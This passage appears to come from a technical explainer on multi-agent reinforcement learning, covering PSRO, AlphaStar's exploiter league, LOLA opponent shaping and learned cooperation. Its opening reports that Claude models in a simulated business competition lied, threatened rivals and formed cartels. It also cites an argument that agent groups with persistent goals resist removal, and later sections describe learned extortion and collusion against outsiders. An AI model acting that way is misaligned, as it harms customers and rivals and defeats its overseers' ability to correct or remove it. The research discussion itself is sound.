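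Anderson, who works for the same foundation, argues that selection will favour groups of agents with more ambitious and persistent goals, because such agents have more reason to recruit others and their groups are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He calls part of the argument speculative and finds mixed evidence for it so far.

The best evidence he gives for the effect of training comes from a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. After Anthropic trained its Claude models to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, the models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in the simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. Successive models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, but it comes closer to identifying a cause than an incident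 log does. To observe selection among deployed agents, a developer would also need records of which versions it kept or withdrew and how each had performed against the others at the time.

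## Changing training so that harmful openings are fewer

A designer who finds an opening should first decide whether to close it, because some openings are useful. The seekers' use of ramps in hide-and-seek led the hiders to learn a new defence, and the division of labour in Allelopathy raised the group's returns. The weakness in KataGo brought no such benefit while it was undiscovered, and it let a much weaker player win.

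Some questions help to separate these cases:

- How do the residents' returns change once everyone has had time to adapt? In the earlier example of coexistence, entrants spread until every agent earned 2.5 instead of 3.
- Does responding to the entrant teach the residents something the designer wants them to know?
- Does anyone outside the population pay for it? Two sellers that learn to keep prices high both gain, but their customers lose.
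- Will the residents still be learning when an entrant finds the opening? An attack that improves them during training can do lasting damage after the designer has frozen their policies.

### Training against every policy found so far

An agent that trains only against its latest opponent can close one opening and reopen an old one, as in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that keeps every policy it has trained. It repeats four steps:

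1. Play the saved policies against one another and record their average returns in a payoff table.
2. Compute a mixture of the saved policies for each player, usually an equilibrium of the table.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the other players' mixtures, which stay fixed.
4. Add the new policies to the table and start again.

Step 3 is the entrant search described earlier, so PSRO repeatedly searches for a niche and adds the entrant as a resident.

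Suppose the only saved policy in rock-paper-scissors is "always rock". The best response is paper. With rock and paper saved, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three saved, the equilibrium is an even mixture, no response beats it on average, and the process stops. If each new policy had trained only against the previous one, the next would have been rock again.

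Other methods follow the same scheme but use a different mixture in step 2. Fictitious play gives equal weight to all earlier policies. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists as further options α-Rank and correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal. For two-player zero-sum games, *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) computes the equilibrium mixture with a linear program.

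With exact best responses and finitely many strategies, the equilibrium version always reaches an equilibrium of a two-player game, because each round either adds a missing strategy or shows that neither player can gain. In the worst case, though, it has to add every strategy in the game, as it did in the example. A trained best response is only approximate, so the guarantee no longer holds. If the learner in step 3 gets stuck, the population will appear to have no openings left.

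The payoff table can also become very large, because it has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each. With 20 policies per player, the table has 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), which trains a fixed number of levels at the same time and doesn't store the full table.

In a game of laser tag, where agents score by tagging each other, independent learners did worse when paired with agents from separate training runs. On the smallest map, these pairs scored 34% less in total than pairs that had trained together, and on the largest map they scored 72% less. With DCH, the losses were about 6% and 15%. In a game of collecting apples, which needs no coordination, even independent learners lost almost nothing. Training against a mixture, as DCH does, helped where agents had become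 too dependent on one partner's habits.

An equilibrium mixture can cause a similar problem by giving no weight to policies that an agent may still meet. Wellman and colleagues report ample evidence that training against such a mixture isn't always the best way to explore. Some later versions of PSRO reward a new policy for differing from the saved ones. Lanctot and colleagues instead guaranteed every saved policy a minimum share of the training games, set by a parameter γ. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, that minimum is 4%. In a small poker game, γ = 0.4 left the fewest openings, while γ = 0.1 was best for exploiting weak opponents.

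In the poker experiments, PSRO and DCH won more against the fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did, but the fictitious-play agent was less exploitable. A designer who chose a method by its winnings against known opponents would therefore have picked one that left larger openings.

### Exploiters in the AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, went further by training some agents to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. All of them started from a policy trained to imitate human players.

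| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself, other current main agents and past players from the whole league | To become strong and robust |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents, or older copies of them while it is losing badly | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past players from the whole league | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

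A main agent plays 35% of its games against itself, 50% against past players, and 15% against past exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat. In the games against past players, the draw favours opponents that beat it. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)^p. Suppose p = 2 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. The agent therefore often plays an exploiter with a rare but effective strategy, which it would seldom meet if it drew evenly from hundreds of players.

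When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation policy, so it has to start looking for a weakness again. League exploiters have a 25% chance of a reset after each saved copy.

This training targets counter-strategies, and old strategies that work again because the main agent has forgotten how to beat them. When Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium of all the saved players, it gave most of its weight to recent ones, which suggests that the league wasn't cycling through the same strategies. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

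Training AlphaStar took a lot of compute. Each of its 12 learning agents used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, about 16,900 chip-days in total, and three quarters of that went to exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to train a similar league while generating data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

#### Why the league still missed openings

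The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust, but the exploiters would also have become less successful if they had gotten worse at searching.

Later evidence at least partly supports the second explanation. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found the same decline in their own version of the AlphaStar league. They also point to published games in which strong human players easily beat the original AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun towers. The exploiters had to find such strategies by exploring freely from the imitation policy while their opponents kept improving.

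Huang and colleagues trained some exploiters to pursue specific strategies. One kind starts as a copy of the main agent and refines a single strategy that already works well. The other follows a sequence of buildings and units that the main agent carries out badly. Their agents also learn to infer what the opponent is doing and earn a reward for useful scouting.

After ten days of training with equal computing resources, each main agent played every saved model from both leagues. The AlphaStar-style agent won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent. The new agent won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The AlphaStar-style agent therefore still had a large opening that its average win rate did not show. The comparison used one race of units on one map, and the AlphaStar version trained for much less time than the original.

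Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts, and they note that this doesn't measure how well an opponent could exploit it over repeated games. Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play 20 games each and look for weaknesses. The agent won 32 of the 60 games, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned about it. A score of 10 out of 20 against one player is compatible with a true win rate from about 27% to 73%, so these matches can't rule out a substantial opening.

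A league can train its agents only against the strategies its exploiters find. The KataGo defences were limited in the same way, because they stopped the known attacks but new attackers found others. AlphaStar's training also penalised agents for departing from the imitation policy, which kept them exploring human strategies but probably made strategies that humans don't use harder to discover.

### Updates that stop learners from going in circles

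A larger set of opponents is one way to prevent cycling. Another is to change the update itself. In the earlier game with payoffs xy and −xy, extragradient steps stopped the players from spiralling outwards, but each step needs two gradient calculations. An optimistic step replaces the second calculation with the gradient from the previous step:

x ← x + η(2y − y_previous)

y ← y − η(2x − x_previous)

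If y has been rising, 2y − y_previous is slightly larger than y, so the player responds to where its opponent seems to be heading. With η = 0.1, optimistic steps approach the equilibrium about as fast as extragradient steps. In this game, optimistic steps converge for any step size up to 0.5, and extragradient steps converge for any step size below 1.

Both players have to take optimistic steps for this method to work. If only one takes optimistic steps of size 0.1 and the other takes ordinary ones, they circle the equilibrium at an almost constant distance. A designer who controls only one agent in a shared environment therefore can't rely on the method to make learning settle.

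Regularization towards a reference policy adds a penalty for moving away from some chosen behaviour. In the same game, let each player lose (τ/2) times the square of its distance from a reference value. Ordinary simultaneous steps now settle if

η < 2τ / (1 + τ²)

But they settle in the wrong place unless the reference was already the equilibrium. If the pair of reference values lies at distance d from the equilibrium, the players stop at distance

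d · τ / √(1 + τ²)

With τ = 0.1 and d = 1, this distance is about 0.1. To reduce it, the resting point becomes the new reference and the players settle again. The distance falls to about 0.01 after the next round, then 0.001, and so on. A weak penalty reduces the distance more in each round but requires smaller steps. A penalty of τ = 1 permits large steps but leaves 71% of the distance after each round.

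DeepNash, a program that DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, uses this scheme with probabilities. Players in Stratego can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces, so the program needs a policy that is hard to exploit without knowing the full position. Training subtracts

τ · log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

from a player's reward for action a, where π is its current policy and π_ref is the reference. The opponent receives the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. When learning has settled, the current policies become the reference for the next round.

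The convergence guarantees for optimistic, extragradient and regularized updates are clearest in two-player zero-sum games with suitable step sizes and exact gradients. Training deep networks relies on estimated gradients instead. AlphaStar's penalty has no such guarantee, because its reference policy stayed fixed at the one trained to imitate humans and the penalty was meant to help exploration.

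Settling into an equilibrium also isn't always an improvement. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a method that reliably finds equilibria will find mutual defection. The repeated game has better equilibria, but independent learners usually don't find them.

### Learning that anticipates another agent's learning

Opponent shaping means that an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what another agent learns. The best-known method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, changes its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁ while treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent raises the return it expects after the other agent's next update. To a first approximation, its update is

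θ₁ ← θ₁ + η ∇₁V₁ + ηκ (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's parameters, η is the agent's own step size and κ is the step size it assumes for the other agent. The first added term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in the other agent would help, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own parameters influence the changes that the other agent will make.

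In the xy game, ∇₂V₁ is x and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is −1, so the extra term is −ηκx. It pulls x towards zero, as the regularization penalty does when the reference is zero. If both players use LOLA with η = κ = 0.1, they follow exactly the same path as with extragradient.

This fits what Foerster and colleagues found in matching pennies, a zero-sum game whose equilibrium is to choose heads half the time. By their measure, LOLA agents with exact gradients played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while naive learners never did.

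#### Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In Foerster and colleagues' version of the dilemma, both players get −1 per round if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each agent remembers the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate gradients from sampled play.

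They also paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner in a separate experiment.

| Return to | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| A naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| A LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA should take over under the invasion test described earlier. A rare LOLA agent earns −1.28 while the naive learners around it earn −1.99, and a rare naive learner earns −1.54 while the LOLA agents around it earn −1.04. LOLA agents would raise the population's average return, unlike the entrants that left everyone worse off. This prediction depends on some process copying successful learning rules, and it covers only these two.

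LOLA also helped in a game where agents pick up coloured coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour, which is the more practical case because an agent rarely has access to a competitor's network.

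#### Later methods

LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also move agents away from a stable fixed point. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), the stable opponent shaping method blends LOLA with a more cautious look-ahead rule to obtain convergence guarantees.

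Other methods treat a long series of the partner's updates as one episode instead of calculating the partner's update, so that an ordinary reinforcement learner can discover how to influence the partner. This requires one agent to learn more slowly than its partner, which can't be true of both agents at once.

#### Cooperation and extortion

The ability that leads two LOLA agents to cooperate can also let a LOLA agent exploit one that only adapts. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. An extorter always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates only 70% of the time after its partner cooperates.

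A partner that always cooperates with the extorter earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round. It would earn 0 by always defecting and 0.2 by alternating, so a partner that learns from its rewards should settle on cooperation. The extorter then earns 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, more than three times what the partner earns. Even so, the partner is playing a best response, and its training record would show steady improvement.

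Freezing the partner before it adapts would hide this opening, as it would for the no-regret learners that an entrant could mislead. Replacing the partner with one that refuses unequal bargains would remove the extorter's gain, but both players would earn less until the extorter changed its behaviour.

### Learning to cooperate with varied partners

Self-play can leave an agent unprepared for partners that behave differently from itself. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* notes that this happens even in games where all players share the same reward. Training with a varied pool of partners is a natural remedy, and a 2026 study at Google suggests it can also lead selfish agents to cooperate.

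VentureBeat reported the result as a way to train language-model agents, but the study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), used small recurrent networks with 128 units. The networks played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs in the extortion example.

Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Agents received no label for their opponent, so they had to work out what they were facing from its moves.

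Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard actor-critic method (A2C) and with predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the game and uses its predictions to favour actions with higher expected returns. Agents trained with either algorithm converged to cooperation with other learners. The results were averaged over 10 seeds.

Two control conditions produced mutual defection instead, one where agents received their opponent's identity or exact strategy at the start and one where they trained only against another learner. The first control is more informative because it kept the varied pool and changed only what the agents knew. For PPI, the second also replaced the data used for initial training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pool.

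#### How extortion led to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by building it up in steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise an opponent during a game and adapt to it, without changing its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. They paired two extorters and let both learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the cooperative behaviour.

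In the second step, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round. With these payoffs, its partner can't have earned more than 0.5, so compared with mutual cooperation, the extorter gained at its partner's expense. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Over five seeds, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also searched over A2C's settings and reported the best-performing ones, so a designer who skipped this search might get worse results.

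The experiment shows that cooperation can emerge without LOLA's assumptions about the other agent's update, but it tested only two players, two actions and one kind of fixed strategy, and agents could see each other's moves perfectly. Other varied pools may not produce cooperation. The control with labels also suggests that the pressure towards cooperation might disappear in deployment, where agents often know which company or model they are dealing with and could use this to treat other learners as a separate case.

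Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could vary their agents' prompts, fine-tuning or policies and train them with standard algorithms. The proposal is worth testing, but the prisoner's dilemma results don't establish that it works for language models. Cooperation between agents may also harm outsiders, as the pricing simulations show, so a training pool meant to produce better teammates could also produce agents that are better at colluding.

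### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

The test results can narrow the choice of remedy. If several rows of the table apply, making one change at a time can show which one worked.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant gains at the residents' expense, and the gain depends on their learned behaviour | Counter-strategy | Add the entrant to the training pool and keep training exploiters | The residents learn to stop this entrant but not similar ones |
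| The entrant gains by avoiding an activity that many residents share | Crowding | Leave the opening, or change the number of agents or the supply of resources | More resources attract more entrants |
| Both gain while they do different work | Complementary work | Leave the opening; if the rewards are very unequal, share some of them | Agents trained on shared rewards may be easy to exploit |
| The gain remains with untrained residents if the environment keeps the trained residents' changes | Lasting change | Limit or reset the harmful change | The reset also removes useful work |
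| Old policies repeatedly become effective again | Cycling | Use more past opponents, or optimistic or regularized updates | Learning settles on a poor equilibrium |
| The entrant gains only while the residents keep learning | An exploitable learning rule | Change the residents' learning rule and train them against agents that try to shape them | Residents learn to extort others |
| Learning settles, but everyone could do better | A poor equilibrium | Try varied partners or opponent shaping | The agents cooperate against outsiders |

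The fourth row applies to the simulated farm only if the designer can separate useful changes from harmful ones. Clearing the ground every winter would stop agents from harvesting crops that others had tended, but it would also remove much of the reason to weed and sow. Restricting the harvest to agents that had helped would be more precise.

After the change, the designer should train several new populations and repeat these checks:

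1. Test the original entrant without retraining it. This shows whether the known gain has disappeared.
2. Train new entrants from several starting points, with at least as much compute as the first search used. This looks for variants and new openings.
3. Repeat the invasion test in both directions, first with frozen residents and then with learning ones.
4. Measure ordinary performance, which a defence can weaken, and the effect on anyone outside the population.

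The second check is necessary because a successful remedy changes which choices earn more reward. In the two-patch example, three foragers settle with two on patch A, where each gets 6, and one on patch B, which yields 5. Suppose the designer raises B's yield to 9 to help the forager there. None of the three now gains by moving. But a fourth forager would previously have got 4 on A and 2.5 on B, and it can now get 4.5 on B. Its gain from choosing B over A has risen from −1.5 to +0.5. If it goes to B, the forager already there will get 4.5 instead of 9.
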